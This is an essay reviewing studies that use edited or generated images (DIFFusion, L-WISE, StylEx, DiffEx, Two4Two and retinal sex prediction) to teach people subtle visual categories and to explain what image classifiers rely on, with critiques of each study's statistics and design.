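The highlighted bird photographs showed people where to look, but not what to look for. An altered image can show that directly, because the viewer sees the same butterfly before and after an edit changes its species. In *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025) used such edits to teach people to tell monarch butterflies from similar-looking viceroys. They also used them to teach the difference between two kinds of simulated gas flow around a black hole, which astronomers call MAD (magnetically arrested) and SANE (standard and normal evolution).

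### Editing with the difference between two averages

DIFFusion edits pictures with a diffusion model. Each of the model's many steps produces a slightly cleaner picture from the current one:

xₜ₋₁ = μ(xₜ, c) + σₜzₜ

Here xₜ is the picture with t steps left, μ is the network's estimate of the next picture, and zₜ is a map of random noise scaled by σₜ. The list of numbers c describes what the picture should show. In DIFFusion, c is an embedding from CLIP, a network that gives similar images similar lists of numbers.

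An edit from monarch to viceroy takes these steps:

1. Add noise to the original photograph x₀, separately for each level from 1 to T, to get a series of pictures from slightly noisy to almost pure noise.
2. Work out which noise maps would take the model from each picture to the next cleaner one, by rearranging the equation: zₜ = (xₜ₋₁ − μ(xₜ, c)) / σₜ. With these maps and the original c, the model rebuilds the photograph.
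3. Average the embeddings of many viceroys, average those of many monarchs, and subtract. The result, Δc, points from the typical monarch to the typical viceroy.
4. Shift the photograph's embedding in that direction: ĉ = c + ωΔc, where ω sets the distance.
5. Run the model again with ĉ and the old noise maps, starting partway through. The maps preserve the pose and background while ĉ changes the species. A later start leaves fewer steps in which the picture can change.
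6. Make up to ten versions, beginning with the weakest edit, and keep the first one that changes the answer of a separate classifier, which combines three networks.

For both butterflies and black holes, Chiquier and colleagues set ω to 2. If a monarch's embedding is at the monarch average, this shift moves it past the viceroy average by the distance between the two averages. The late start limits how much of the shift appears in the picture, but the target is still an exaggerated viceroy.

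The method needs few images. The edited pictures stopped getting closer to the originals once the averages included about 50 images per class. But like the mugshot generator, the diffusion model is limited to what it has learned to draw. Only 31% of its butterfly edits changed the classifier's answer before Chiquier and colleagues trained it further on butterflies, compared with all of them afterwards.

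### Three minutes of study

The participants were students who volunteered in exchange for baked goods and knew nothing about either subject. In three groups of ten, they studied for three minutes, then labeled 50 images, half from each class. One group spent all three minutes on a folder of labeled images. The other two spent one minute on the folder and two on videos in which original images turned into edited ones, with a minute for each direction. One of these groups watched videos made with DIFFusion, and the other watched videos made with the best competing method, which represents each class by an invented word that the model learns from examples.

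| Study material | Black holes: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | Butterflies: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled images only | 78.6% (13.7) | 61.6% (22.8) |
| Labeled images and the competing method's videos | 77.2% (11.5) | 62.8% (16.8) |
| Labeled images and DIFFusion's videos | 90.8% (4.8) | 87.8% (10.4) |

DIFFusion's advantage over labeled images alone is statistically significant for both black holes (p = 0.016) and butterflies (p = 0.004). With ten people per group, the size of the advantage is uncertain. The 95% range is about 3 to 22 points for black holes and about 10 to 43 for butterflies.

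The comparison with the other video group is more informative, because both groups divided their time in the same way and watched images change. Chiquier and colleagues don't report a test of this difference, but the means and standard deviations in the table give p-values of about 0.003 for black holes and 0.001 for butterflies, so watching videos was not enough by itself. The competing method may have been a weak baseline on black holes, though. Chiquier and colleagues chose it because it changed images the least, and on black holes it changed the classifier's prediction only half the time. They showed participants only the successful edits, but some may have been too faint to learn from.

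The paper describes no guessing or feedback during the three minutes, so there is no learning curve. It also doesn't explicitly state that the 50 test images were unaltered, or that participants hadn't already seen them in the folder. Repeated images would mostly have helped the group that spent all its time on the folder, so they can't explain DIFFusion's advantage. Edited images in the test could explain part of it. But the test probably used only new, unaltered images, in which case the training transferred to them successfully.

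The butterfly scores of the group that saw only labeled images had a standard deviation of 22.8 points, compared with the roughly 7 points expected if everyone had guessed. Seven people scoring close to 50% and three close to 95% would give roughly the observed average and spread, so probably a few people found the difference and most didn't. With DIFFusion's videos, nine out of ten scored above 80%, as expected if matched pairs mainly help people find the feature that matters.

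Entomologists already recognise viceroys by a black line that crosses the wing. Telling participants to look for that line might have worked as well as training them on altered images, but nobody tried it. Participants couldn't have been given a similar instruction for black holes, because Chiquier and colleagues write that astronomers have no established verbal description of how MAD and SANE images differ. Yet people who saw only labeled black holes averaged 78.6%, far better than people who saw only labeled butterflies, so the difference may be fairly easy to see even though experts can't put it into words.

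Chiquier and colleagues studied the edited images and named some differences themselves. SANE images have more uniform wisps, and MAD images have a more prominent photon ring, the bright ring of light around the black hole. They say that black hole experts had not identified these features. The project page for *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion* describes the spots along the viceroy butterfly's wings as "scaley" or "gothic", which suggests that some differences are hard to name.

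These names have not been tested with the checks that Ludwig and Mullainathan used against the inkblot problem. The researchers looked for the features in their own pictures, and the study reports only how well participants labeled images, not how they would have described them. Checking the names should be easy for black holes, since a program could measure the brightness of the ring and the evenness of the wisps in many simulated images and compare the two classes.

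### Why this doesn't make a classifier legible

When Ludwig and Mullainathan morphed faces in latent space, the detention model's gradient determined what changed. In DIFFusion, the classifier determines only how strong an edit to keep. The direction of the edit, Δc, depends on the class labels and CLIP, and would be the same with a different classifier.

The edit can therefore change features that the classifier does not use. The viceroy edits add the black line, shrink the head and alter the spots on the wings. If the classifier uses only the line, the edit will still change the classification, and a participant may learn to look at the head instead.

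The edit can also miss features that the classifier uses. Imagine that each wing has either large or small spots, and that the spots on a viceroy's two wings always match while those on a monarch's never do. If large spots are equally common on each wing in both species, then the average spot size on each wing is the same for both. Unless CLIP encodes whether the wings match, Δc contains no information about spots, even though a classifier could identify every butterfly from them.

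Chiquier and colleagues report something similar with backgrounds. When they edited photographs of squirreltail, a grass from dry climates, into Canada wild rye, which grows in humid ones, the edits changed the scenery more than the plant. But in a set of dog photographs where dachshunds tend to appear in the jungle and corgis in the desert, the edits mostly changed the dog. They suggest this is because the two breeds differ more visibly than the grasses do, and because a dog stands out more clearly from its background.

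They present this as a way to reveal bias in a dataset, and it does so for the grasses. But a classifier trained on the dog photographs could easily rely on the jungle and desert backgrounds, and these edits would hardly show it. Someone taught with the edited dogs would learn about dachshunds and corgis but might be unable to predict that classifier's answer for a corgi in the jungle.

The user study is good evidence that generated pairs can teach people a category, including one that experts had no verbal rule for. It doesn't show that people learned what a classifier relies on, because their answers were scored against the true class and the edits didn't follow any classifier's decision.

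### Exaggerating images with a robust network

Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), in *L-WISE*, taught people with image edits that do follow a classifier. The edits move each pixel along the classifier's gradient, which usually produces changes nobody can see. To avoid this, the researchers changed the classifier instead of adding a generator. They trained it to give the right answer even when images were slightly altered in whatever way would most mislead it. A network trained like this is called robust. It has learned to ignore many invisible patterns, so its gradient points more often to changes that people can recognise.

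For an image x, they look for the change δ that maximises

L(true class, x + δ) − average of L(other classes, x + δ)

subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. L is the network's raw score for a class, before it converts the scores to probabilities, and ε limits the total change. With ε = 8, the largest value in the main learning experiments, each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 colour image changes by about 5 brightness levels out of 255 on average, if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The edit does not move an image toward another class. It makes a melanoma look more like a melanoma.

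Talbot and colleagues first tested whether such edits help people recognise familiar things. They showed 62 people photographs of 16 kinds of animal for 17 milliseconds each. People identified 75% of the originals and 84% of the images exaggerated with ε = 20. Three ordinary photo-enhancement tools, which adjust properties such as lighting and contrast, made no significant difference even though they changed the pixels more. In a comparison of networks, edits from one without robust training also had almost no effect.

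That last result limits how well the method can help someone understand an existing model. If the model isn't robust, following its gradient produces pictures that people learn nothing from. Retraining it to be robust produces useful pictures, but they show what the retrained model relies on, which may differ from what the original relied on.

### From exaggerated to ordinary images

In the learning experiments, people learned to distinguish four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion or two kinds of colon tissue. The moth and skin lesion classes were given Greek names at random, so that familiar names couldn't reveal the answer. Participants classified 128 training images and were told the right answer after each guess, then classified 40 new images without feedback. The new images were unaltered and randomly chosen, to test whether what people had learned in training transferred to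 ordinary images.

The method, which Talbot and colleagues call L-WISE, exaggerates images strongly at first (ε = 8), then halves ε after each block of 16 images. It also starts with the easiest tenth of the images and gradually adds harder ones. Easy images are those whose true class gets a high score from the robust network, and this score also predicts how often people classify an image correctly. The last two blocks use randomly chosen, unaltered images, as the control group's training does throughout.

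On the colon tissue task, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, accuracy was about 63.5% in the control group and 68% with L-WISE (p = 0.023). For the other tasks, where guessing gives 25%, Talbot and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately, with about 30 people in each group and 60 in the control groups.

| Training images | Accuracy on unaltered moths | Accuracy on unaltered skin lesions |
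|---|---|---|
| Random, unaltered | 47% | 38% |
| Exaggerated, with the exaggeration fading | 58% | 45% |
| Exaggerated by the same amounts, in shuffled order | 53% | 39% |
| Unaltered, easy ones first | 49% | 44% |
| Unaltered, equally easy, in shuffled order | 58% | 45% |
| Exaggerated and easy ones first (L-WISE) | 60% | 47% |

Talbot and colleagues report gains of 33% to 72% from L-WISE, measured as relative increases in accuracy above chance. On moths, for example, the margin above chance grew from 22 to 35 percentage points. Participants trained with L-WISE also finished the training 20% to 23% faster than the control group.

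Exaggeration alone raised accuracy by 11 points on moths and 7 on skin lesions, so what people learned from altered images carried over to unaltered ones. Shuffling the order of the exaggerated images removed nearly all of the benefit on skin lesions.

However, people learned as much from unaltered images that the network had rated as easy. Neither exaggeration alone nor the shuffled easy images differed significantly from the full method in test accuracy. Talbot and colleagues suggest that the two approaches may work for the same reason, because easy images already show the relevant features clearly and have fewer distracting ones. If so, a researcher with plenty of photographs could get much of the benefit by choosing easy ones, without the risks of editing.

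A pilot experiment on skin lesions shows one of those risks. Training began with much stronger exaggeration (ε = 20), which was steadily reduced. When the exaggeration stopped near the end of training, participants' accuracy suddenly fell, and their test scores were not significantly better than the control group's. Talbot and colleagues suspect that participants had learned exaggerated features and couldn't recognise the subtler real ones. The pilot studies also used a different online platform from the main experiments, so the strength of the edits may not fully explain the result. Still, the same thing could have happened in the training with morphed mugshots, which included no transfer test.

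The edits had other side effects. Strongly exaggerated benign moles tended to become similar smooth, uniform blobs. This shows how they differ from melanomas, which are often irregular, but hides how much real moles vary. In one photograph of an antelope, something like a second antelope appeared in the foreground. In another, the edit blurred or nearly erased some buffalo standing behind the antelope. This makes the photograph a clearer example of its label, but might give a learner the wrong idea of where antelopes are found.

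It is also unclear which changes to the images people learned from. Talbot and colleagues point to the moth *Idaea biselata*, whose distinctive wing spots grow larger in the edited images. But participants trained with L-WISE recognised 42% of the *biselata* photographs, only slightly more than the control group's 36%. For *Idaea seriata*, the figures were 63% with L-WISE and 43% in the control group. The differences between species are too uncertain to rank, as Talbot and colleagues acknowledge, but there is no evidence here that the most obvious edit taught people the most.

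The L-WISE edits come from a model's decision, but the test, like the bird tests, scored people by the true class. It therefore doesn't show whether people also learned the model's mistakes.

### Switching between the original and the exaggeration

The L-WISE experiments showed one version of each image. A later study showed the original and exaggerated versions together, which is closer to training with contrastive pairs, except that both versions belong to the same class. In *Emulating and Enhancing Human Visual Perception and Learning with Image-Computable Models*, Talbot (2026) reports a randomised study with 147 doctors in their first year of pathology training. They practised classifying prostate tissue as benign or malignant, and breast tissue as benign, atypical or malignant.

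Participants always classified unaltered images. The feedback screen then showed one group an exaggerated version, with a button to switch instantly between it and the original. The control group saw the original again. After 96 training cases for each tissue, participants classified 48 new cases without feedback, then took another test two to three weeks later.

The edits were as strong as those in the failed pilot (ε = 20), but were made in one large step instead of many small ones. With repeated steps, each change alters the gradient for the next, and features that weren't in the original can gradually form. A single step uses only the gradient at the original image, so it mostly amplifies existing features. It can also produce cruder side effects, such as patches of changed colour.

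On prostate tissue, the group with the exaggerated images scored 74.3% on the immediate test and the control group scored 69.7%. Their later scores, 68.9% and 66.4%, didn't differ significantly. The pattern was reversed on breast tissue, where the groups scored about the same at first (59.8% and 58.4%) but differed significantly two to three weeks later (58.6% and 53.2%).

Talbot speculates that the help made the prostate task too easy for lasting learning and reduced the harder breast task to a useful level of difficulty. A simpler explanation is that the training had a similar, modest effect each time and chance determined which results reached significance. The estimates in all four comparisons are compatible with an increase of about 25% in the odds of a correct answer.

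The group with the exaggerated images had also practised on easier cases first, so these results don't isolate the effect of switching between versions. A follow-up experiment on prostate tissue isolated that effect in 446 people with no medical training. Seeing the exaggerated versions, with no change to the choice of cases, raised the odds of a correct test answer by 21% (95% range 2% to 45%), which would take someone from 60% correct to about 64.5%. Choosing easier cases without exaggerating them raised the odds by 40%.

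The exaggerated versions helped most with hard cases, where they raised the odds of a correct answer by 43%, and had no measurable effect on easy ones. On hard cases, people who saw only the exaggerated versions did better than people who had both kinds of help. Talbot attributes this to the choice of easy training cases, which leaves little for the exaggeration to reveal. This is a reason to show a learner altered images even when plenty of easy photographs are available.

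The strong edits failed in the pilot but may have worked here because participants could compare them with the originals and never had to answer from an exaggerated image. This is a guess, since the tissue and the editing method also differed. No group switched between the original and a version with an equally large but irrelevant change, so the study can't show how much of the benefit comes from the features the network exaggerated and how much from looking at a hard case more closely.

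## Faces, animals and medical scans: pairs that change one attribute at a time

Morphing a mugshot can simultaneously change every feature that affects the model's prediction, and people tend to notice the most visible change first. This is why most of the first group missed heavy-facedness. StylEx, which Google researchers introduced in *Explaining in Style* (2021), makes a separate pair for each attribute. One pair might differ only in whether the face has glasses, and another only in how thick the eyebrows are.

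### Training the generator with the classifier

StylEx builds on StyleGAN2, a GAN whose generator has many internal settings called style coordinates. Changing one coordinate often changes one visible property of the image, such as hair colour. But an ordinary GAN learns only to make realistic images, so it may never learn to draw a detail that a particular classifier depends on.

The researchers therefore used the classifier to train the generator. An encoder E converts a real image x into a list of numbers, and the generator G redraws the image from that list and the classifier's output C(x):

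x′ = G(E(x), C(x))

Training rewards redrawn images that look realistic and resemble the original. It also penalizes the difference between the classifier's probabilities for the redrawn image, C(x′), and those for the original, C(x), measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(C(x′) ‖ C(x)). If the generator smooths away a small blood spot in an eye and the classifier's diagnosis changes, the penalty rises.

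The penalty matters most when the classifier depends on fine detail. The researchers measured how often changing up to ten coordinates reversed a classifier's output. For a classifier that detects a diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, the changes reversed the output for every image, but for none when the generator was trained without the classifier, because that generator produced only healthy eyes. For a classifier of people's apparent age, the figures were 94% and 93%, so the penalty made almost no difference.

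To find the coordinates that matter for an answer such as "dog", StylEx takes these steps:

1. Collect images that the classifier doesn't label "dog". Move each coordinate up and then down in each image, and record how much the score for "dog" changes.
2. Average the changes over all the images, and keep the coordinate and direction with the largest average rise.
3. Set aside the images in which this one change raised the score by more than a chosen threshold.
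4. Repeat with the remaining images until none are left or the list is long enough.

An animation then shows an image changing as one coordinate moves. The search has already run the classifier on such edits, so it tests the link between the edit and the prediction directly, whereas the link between grooming ratings and predicted detention rested on a correlation. But averaging across images can hide an attribute whose effect depends on the rest of the image. If longer ears raise the score for half the images and lower it equally for the other half, the average effect is zero.

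### Recognising an edit

In the first user study, participants saw four animations. The two on the left showed the same attribute changing. One of the two on the right showed that attribute and the other showed a different one, and participants had to pick the match. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The study used the six highest-ranked attributes from StylEx and six from an earlier method by Wu and co-workers, which looks for coordinates that differ between two labeled classes.

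The table compares these scores with the share of images for which changing up to ten attributes reversed the classifier's answer.

| Classifier | StylEx: correct matches | StylEx: answers reversed | Earlier method: correct matches | Earlier method: answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent gender | 96.0% | 83.2% | 78.3% | 14.3% |
| Apparent age | 98.3% | 93.9% | 85.0% | 16.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.6% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 14.6% |
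| Cats or dogs | 93.3% | 25.0% | 65.0% | 1.0% |

The high scores show that people can recognise an edit when they see it again, but not that they can predict the classifier, because nobody had to say which version of an image the classifier would score higher. People could do just as well on a coordinate with no effect on the classifier if it changed something conspicuous. The leaf results come close to demonstrating this, since people matched the two methods' edits equally well even though the StylEx edits reversed the classifier's answer six times as often.

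Researchers could use the same animations to test whether people can predict the classifier's scores. They could show the first and last frames side by side, ask which gets the higher score for "dog", and give the right answer after each guess. A learning curve for each attribute would show which attributes people can use to make these predictions.

In the second study, other participants watched four animations of one attribute and used one to four words to describe the most prominent change. The researchers used only faces, cats and dogs, since people were more likely to choose the same words for familiar things. For all but one of the StylEx attributes, all the descriptions shared a word. Everyone used "glasses" for the attribute with the largest effect on apparent age. For the earlier method, fewer than half of the attributes had a word that everyone used.

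The StylEx participants agreed with each other much more than those in the mugshot study, where nearly 40% mentioned grooming. However, added glasses are easier to describe than a difference in grooming, and the StylEx participants saw one attribute at a time. They also had to name only the most prominent change, so their answers wouldn't reveal a side effect such as deeper wrinkles around the eyes.

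### Starting with the name

*Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024) names attributes before editing the images instead of after. Its method, DiffEx, uses GPT-4 to list possible attributes from sample images, from broad ones such as a beard to subtypes such as a goatee. A diffusion model then adds each attribute to the images, and DiffEx averages the classifier's scores for the edited images. DiffEx keeps the highest-scoring broad attributes and tests their subtypes, keeping a subtype only if it scores higher than its parent.

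Every edit therefore has a name, and nobody has to train a new generator for each classifier. Adding a collar, for example, made a cat-or-dog classifier much more likely to label the animal a dog. Kazimi and colleagues suggest that collars were more common on dogs than on cats in its training photographs. A person who learned only how dogs differ from cats would be unlikely to predict the collar's effect.

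DiffEx can find only features that GPT-4 lists and the diffusion model can draw. The list for faces, in the supplement to *Explaining in Diffusion*, includes "full face" and "wide face", which are close to what the second group of mugshot participants described. A long list can therefore include features that a researcher wouldn't have thought to test. But the diffusion model failed to add a mole, a nose ring or large earlobes, so DiffEx could miss a classifier's reliance on any of these.

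Some of the names are also not very informative. For a classifier of retinal disease, the attribute with the largest effect was named "glaucoma". That is a diagnosis, and a viewer can't tell from it which visible change in the picture moved the score.

In one of their two main user studies, Kazimi and colleagues had 50 people compare original and edited images and rate the edits from 1 to 5. Faces averaged 3.7 for showing the intended change and 3.2 for leaving everything else alone, and birds averaged 3.4 and 3.2. A score of 3.2 is barely above the scale's midpoint of 3, though Kazimi and colleagues conclude that the edits kept unrelated changes to a minimum. If an edit meant to change a bird's beak also changes its head, the classifier may be responding to the head.

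In the other study, 35 people looked at edited images of birds and chose which of four attributes best described the feature highlighted in the last image. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time. They chose correctly 88.4% of the time with DiffEx, 76.5% with StylEx and 53% with Grad-CAM, a kind of saliency map.

StylEx's 76.5% is the more informative figure because participants saw only the edited image and had to recognise the change for themselves. With DiffEx, they also saw the name of the attribute, so they could read the answer. The figures therefore do not show that DiffEx explains a classifier best.

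The comparison also puts the saliency map at a disadvantage. In one example, the researchers changed the beak's shape, and the map highlighted both the beak and a wing. The study counted only "beak shape" as correct. If the classifier did rely partly on the wing, the map was accurate, but a participant who answered "wing" because of it would be marked wrong.

### What doctors see in altered scans

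In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues applied StylEx to eight medical tasks, using chest X-rays and photographs of the retina and outer eye. They showed the edited images to a panel of engineers, social scientists and medical specialists. The specialists suggested what was changing in the images, and the whole panel discussed why the classifier might respond to it.

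Some attributes matched signs doctors already knew. The model predicted a higher probability of a cataract when spokes extended into the lens, and of an abnormal X-ray when the left side of the heart was enlarged. These attributes served as a check that the method could recover known features, as age did in the mugshot study.

Other attributes probably had more to do with how the data were collected. Heavier eyeliner raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin, which is common among women of reproductive age, and also went with a higher predicted probability that the patient was female. For a classifier that predicts poor blood sugar control, a paler eyelid margin raised the score, and the panel suggested a link to gland disease in people with diabetes. A saliency map might well have looked much the same for the eyeliner and the eyelid margin.

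Another attribute was a pale ring around the cornea, which is more common in older people. A thicker ring lowered the predicted probability of poor blood sugar control, although blood sugar tends to rise with age. The panel thought this was because the photographs came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remain are relatively healthy. This is plausible, but it can't be tested with the edited images, which show only that the classifier responds to the ring.

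Lang and colleagues report that experts could sometimes see a change in the animation but couldn't clearly describe it. They also contradict themselves about how exposure affects the model's predictions on chest X-rays. In the results section they write that overexposed, darker images raised the predicted probability of an abnormality, but in the abstract and discussion they write that underexposed images did. Showing people both versions of an image and asking which one the model scores higher would test whether they had learned the direction of the effect.

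Lang and colleagues emphasise that the panel's interpretations are hypotheses. One ophthalmologist interpreted all the eye photographs and one radiologist all the X-rays, so it is unclear whether other doctors would have named the same features. The researchers could have tested how readily specialists find medical meaning in irrelevant changes by including a few edits that had no effect on the classifier, without telling the panel.

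### Learning to tell a patient's sex from the retina

One of the classifiers predicted a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which ophthalmologists don't learn to do. Another model, described in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021), reached an AUC of 0.93 on this task. When StylEx made the blood vessels behind the retina more visible, the classifier became more likely to predict "male". Earlier research had suggested the opposite, so Lang and colleagues' panel suspected that the result came from a quirk of the dataset, such as differences in short-sightedness or pigmentation between the men and women in it.

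Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, taught people to tell male from female retinal photographs. They first trained a classifier on about 3,300 images, then examined saliency maps and used the classifier's gradient to edit photographs so that they scored as more male or more female. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc, the bright spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

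The researchers used these pictures to form 14 hypotheses about how male and female eyes differ, then measured the features in real photographs. Nine differences appeared in a first set of 100 photographs, and five of those appeared again in a new set of 400. In both sets, men's vessels had more branches, more branching points and a greater total length, and covered more of one quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker in men. The difference in optic disc size fell from 0.71 standard deviations in the first set to 0.12 in the second, where it was no longer significant.

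The participants were 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. In each trial they saw one man's retina and one woman's and had to pick the man's. Without feedback, they did 100 trials before about 15 minutes of training and another 100 after it. The training began with a short illustrated presentation of the differences, followed by practice on 50 pairs in which participants learned the right answer after each guess.

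| | Ophthalmologists | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.6% | 52.0% |
| During practice with feedback | 74.3% | 80.2% |
| After training | 65.9% | 66.2% |

Neither group did significantly better than chance at first, and both improved by about 14 points. Practice from the first 100 trials is unlikely to explain this on its own, because those trials gave no feedback. But every participant received both the presentation and the practice pairs, so the experiment can't show which helped. A group given only the practice pairs would have shown whether people can find the differences without any description.

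The scores after training had a standard deviation of about four points. Luck alone can produce up to 4.7 over 100 trials, so there is no sign that a few people learned the task and the rest guessed, as may have happened with the butterflies. A short explanation that gives everyone the same rule would produce scores this similar.

It is less clear why people did better during practice than afterwards. The practice pairs may have been easier, since people scored well on them while still learning, or people may have forgotten some of what they learned once the feedback stopped.

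Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) reports that Ipek Oruç, who supervised the study, thinks scores far below 100% mean further differences remain to be discovered. The high AUCs of other models support this. But Delavari and colleagues' own classifier had an AUC of only 0.658 on one set of test photographs and 0.728 on another. It would therefore have got about 66% to 73% right in the participants' task, and people who learned exactly what it had learned could do no better.

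Delavari and colleagues take the similar scores as consistent with people having adopted everything the classifier had learned, but the two could be similarly accurate without having learned the same things. By the same calculation as for the warblers, a person who is right on 66% of pairs and a classifier that is right on 70% will agree on only 56% if their mistakes are unrelated. Comparing the participants' answers with the classifier's on each pair would show how much they had in common.

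The five named differences may not account for the participants' scores. In the larger set of photographs, the largest difference was 0.30 standard deviations. If the measurements are roughly normally distributed, someone who measured that feature perfectly and judged by it alone would be right on about 58% of pairs. Combining all five features would give about 65% if they were independent, but three of them describe the same network of vessels, and counting those as one reduces the figure to 62%. Participants judged by eye and got 66%. They may have learned something from the practice pairs that the presentation didn't mention, or the test may have used pairs with larger differences than usual.

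The named features also describe differences between men's and women's eyes, and the classifier might not use them. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work that predicted young adults' sex with an AUC of 0.779. That work used measurements chosen without an image classifier, including the colour around the optic disc and the position of an artery. Testing whether Delavari and colleagues' classifier uses the dark area around the disc would require lightening that area in a photograph and running the classifier again.

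### One attribute or all of them

Changing every feature at once can make participants' scores overstate their knowledge of the model. Suppose a model gives equal weight to ten independent features, and morphing moves all ten in the direction that raises the prediction. A person who has learned just one of them will pick the right image every time. With two random photographs, relying on that feature will often lead them to pick the image with the lower prediction. If the features are normally distributed, a person who knows k of the ten will agree with the model on ½ + arcsin(√(k/10))/π of random pairs, which is 60% for one feature and 75% for five.

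Pairs that change a single attribute avoid this problem, because a person who knows only about glasses has to guess when only the eyebrows change. Researchers can therefore measure how well people learn each attribute without a conspicuous one hiding a subtle one.

But someone who has learned the effect of each attribute separately may still be unable to predict the model's output on ordinary photographs. If one face has glasses and the other has grey hair, she needs to know which matters more. The combined effect of two attributes may also differ from the sum of their separate effects. Kazimi and colleagues found that changing only a woman's lip colour or only her eye makeup hardly affected an age classifier, while changing both shifted its output strongly towards a younger age. A search that tests one attribute at a time would rank both near the bottom.

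A list of attributes can also become too long to learn. The ten highest-ranked StylEx attributes reversed the cat-or-dog classifier's answer for only a quarter of the images, and reversing it for 94% took 40 attributes.

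## Tests where the feature the model uses is known in advance

Ludwig and Mullainathan could check the name "well-groomed" only by correlating people's ratings with the detention model's predictions, because nobody knew what the model really used. Researchers who plant the feature can mark every answer right or wrong. They can also ask about features the model ignores and count how often people wrongly accept them. Most experiments so far did not include this count, so a participant who named a wrong feature could be hard to tell from one who named the right feature.

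A model may not use a feature planted in its training images, so researchers also have to measure how the trained model responds when the feature changes. This is easiest with images that a program generates to specification.

### Animals made of blocks

The Two4Two pictures show two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each built from eight blocks. One pair of legs is closer to the middle of the body on a Peeky than on a Stretchy. The two animals are equally common within a narrow range of leg positions, so a classifier can benefit from using other features.

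*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* plants two such clues, colour and block shape. When the legs are ambiguous, Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour helps exactly when the legs don't. When the legs are clear, the blocks are mostly cube-like on Peekies and rounder on Stretchies. Block shape is random when the legs are ambiguous, so it adds nothing to what the legs reveal, but a classifier might still pick it up. The background colour and the animal's posture are unrelated to the class.

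The researchers then changed one attribute at a time and reran the classifier. They recorded how often its answer reversed and how much of the change in its raw score a linear fit to the attribute explained (R²). A high R² means changing the attribute moves the score in a consistent direction.

The main study recruited 240 people with academic degrees through Prolific and kept 192, after excluding those whose written answers suggested that they had copied text or misunderstood the task. Each person watched three short tutorial videos, studied one kind of explanation, and judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the system, earning £0.40 for each correct answer. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

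One group saw a plain grid of 50 pictures in five columns, sorted by the classifier's score from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy. Another saw a grid where each row showed one picture changing step by step from one answer to the other. The last group saw example pictures with highlighted regions representing "concepts", which are recurring patterns in the network's internal activity.

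| Attribute and correct answer | Answers reversed by changing it | R² | Sorted grid | Counterfactual images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position (relevant) | 41.7% | 0.933 | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 7.1% | 0.751 | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 3.9% | 0.307 | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 2.6% | 0.006 | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
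| Posture (irrelevant) | 3.5% (turning), 3.6% (bending) | 0.001, 0.000 | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

The study does support the claim that counterfactual images did no better than a sorted grid. The two groups' totals differ by 3.7 points, which is not significant (p = 0.44). The grid's own score varied by more than that between this study and a preliminary one, in which 43 people scored 73.4% with it.

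But this is weak evidence that the two methods are equally good. If each person's five answers were independent, the 95% range for the advantage of counterfactual images would run from about −2 to +9 points. The total also combines differences in opposite directions. People who saw counterfactual images did 23 points better on colour and 14 points better on leg position, but 17 points worse on the background. All three differences remained significant after a correction for multiple tests, although the researchers hadn't planned these comparisons. Colin and colleagues say the study found none of the tested explanations useful, which fits the totals but not the result for colour.

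Colour was the hardest relevant attribute to identify. Only 49% of people judged it correctly in the preliminary study, and 43% did in a 30-person pilot described in *Two4Two*. The result for leg position is less informative because leg position determines whether an animal is a Peeky or a Stretchy, so participants could have called it relevant without learning anything about the classifier.

### Why the sorted grid did so well

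The counterfactual images in this study had an advantage over the morphed mugshots, because the classifier was also the generator. It is an invertible network, which turns a picture x into a list of numbers z = φ(x) without losing any information, so the picture can always be recovered as x = φ⁻¹(z). The score is a weighted sum of those numbers, f(x) = wᵀz + b. To make an edited picture, the researchers add a multiple of the weights and run the network backwards:

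x̃ = φ⁻¹(z + αw)

The score of the new picture is wᵀ(z + αw) + b, which is exactly αwᵀw higher than the old score. The generator can produce every feature that the classifier uses, whereas a generator of mugshots, for example, might be unable to produce a neck tattoo that a classifier relies on.

Side effects remained a problem. The researchers trained a second network to estimate each attribute of an image on a scale from 0 to 1, and applied it to the rows of counterfactual images. Within a row, leg position changed by 0.66 on average, block shape by 0.62 and animal colour by 0.44. The background changed by only 0.045, but in their written answers 21 participants reported a change and 29 reported none. Of the 21, 12 concluded that the background was relevant and 9 that the change was too slight to matter. About 13 of the 62 people in the group got the background wrong, so this slight change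 can explain nearly all of those mistakes.

The size of a visible change was also a poor guide to its importance. Block shape changed more than colour in the edited pictures, but colour had a larger and more consistent effect on the classifier. This didn't make participants' answers wrong, because they only had to say "relevant" or "irrelevant". Many might have put shape above colour if the researchers had asked for a ranking, much as the mugshot participants noticed beards before jaws.

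The choice of attributes favoured the grid. A sorted grid shows which attributes correlate with the classifier's answers, but not which ones cause them. Cube-like blocks were common at the Peeky end because clear Peekies have cube-like blocks. The grid would have looked much the same if the classifier had ignored shape, and the 93% of people who called shape relevant would then have been wrong. In fact the classifier did use shape, and the two attributes it was supposed to ignore were unrelated to the class. The study therefore included no attribute that correlated with the answer without influencing it. Such attributes are common in real photographs and should mislead people who see a grid.

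The researchers could easily add a condition in which posture is tied to the class but the classifier is trained to ignore it. They could confirm that it does by changing posture alone, then repeat the study. If counterfactual images are better at showing what a model relies on, their advantage should appear in this condition.

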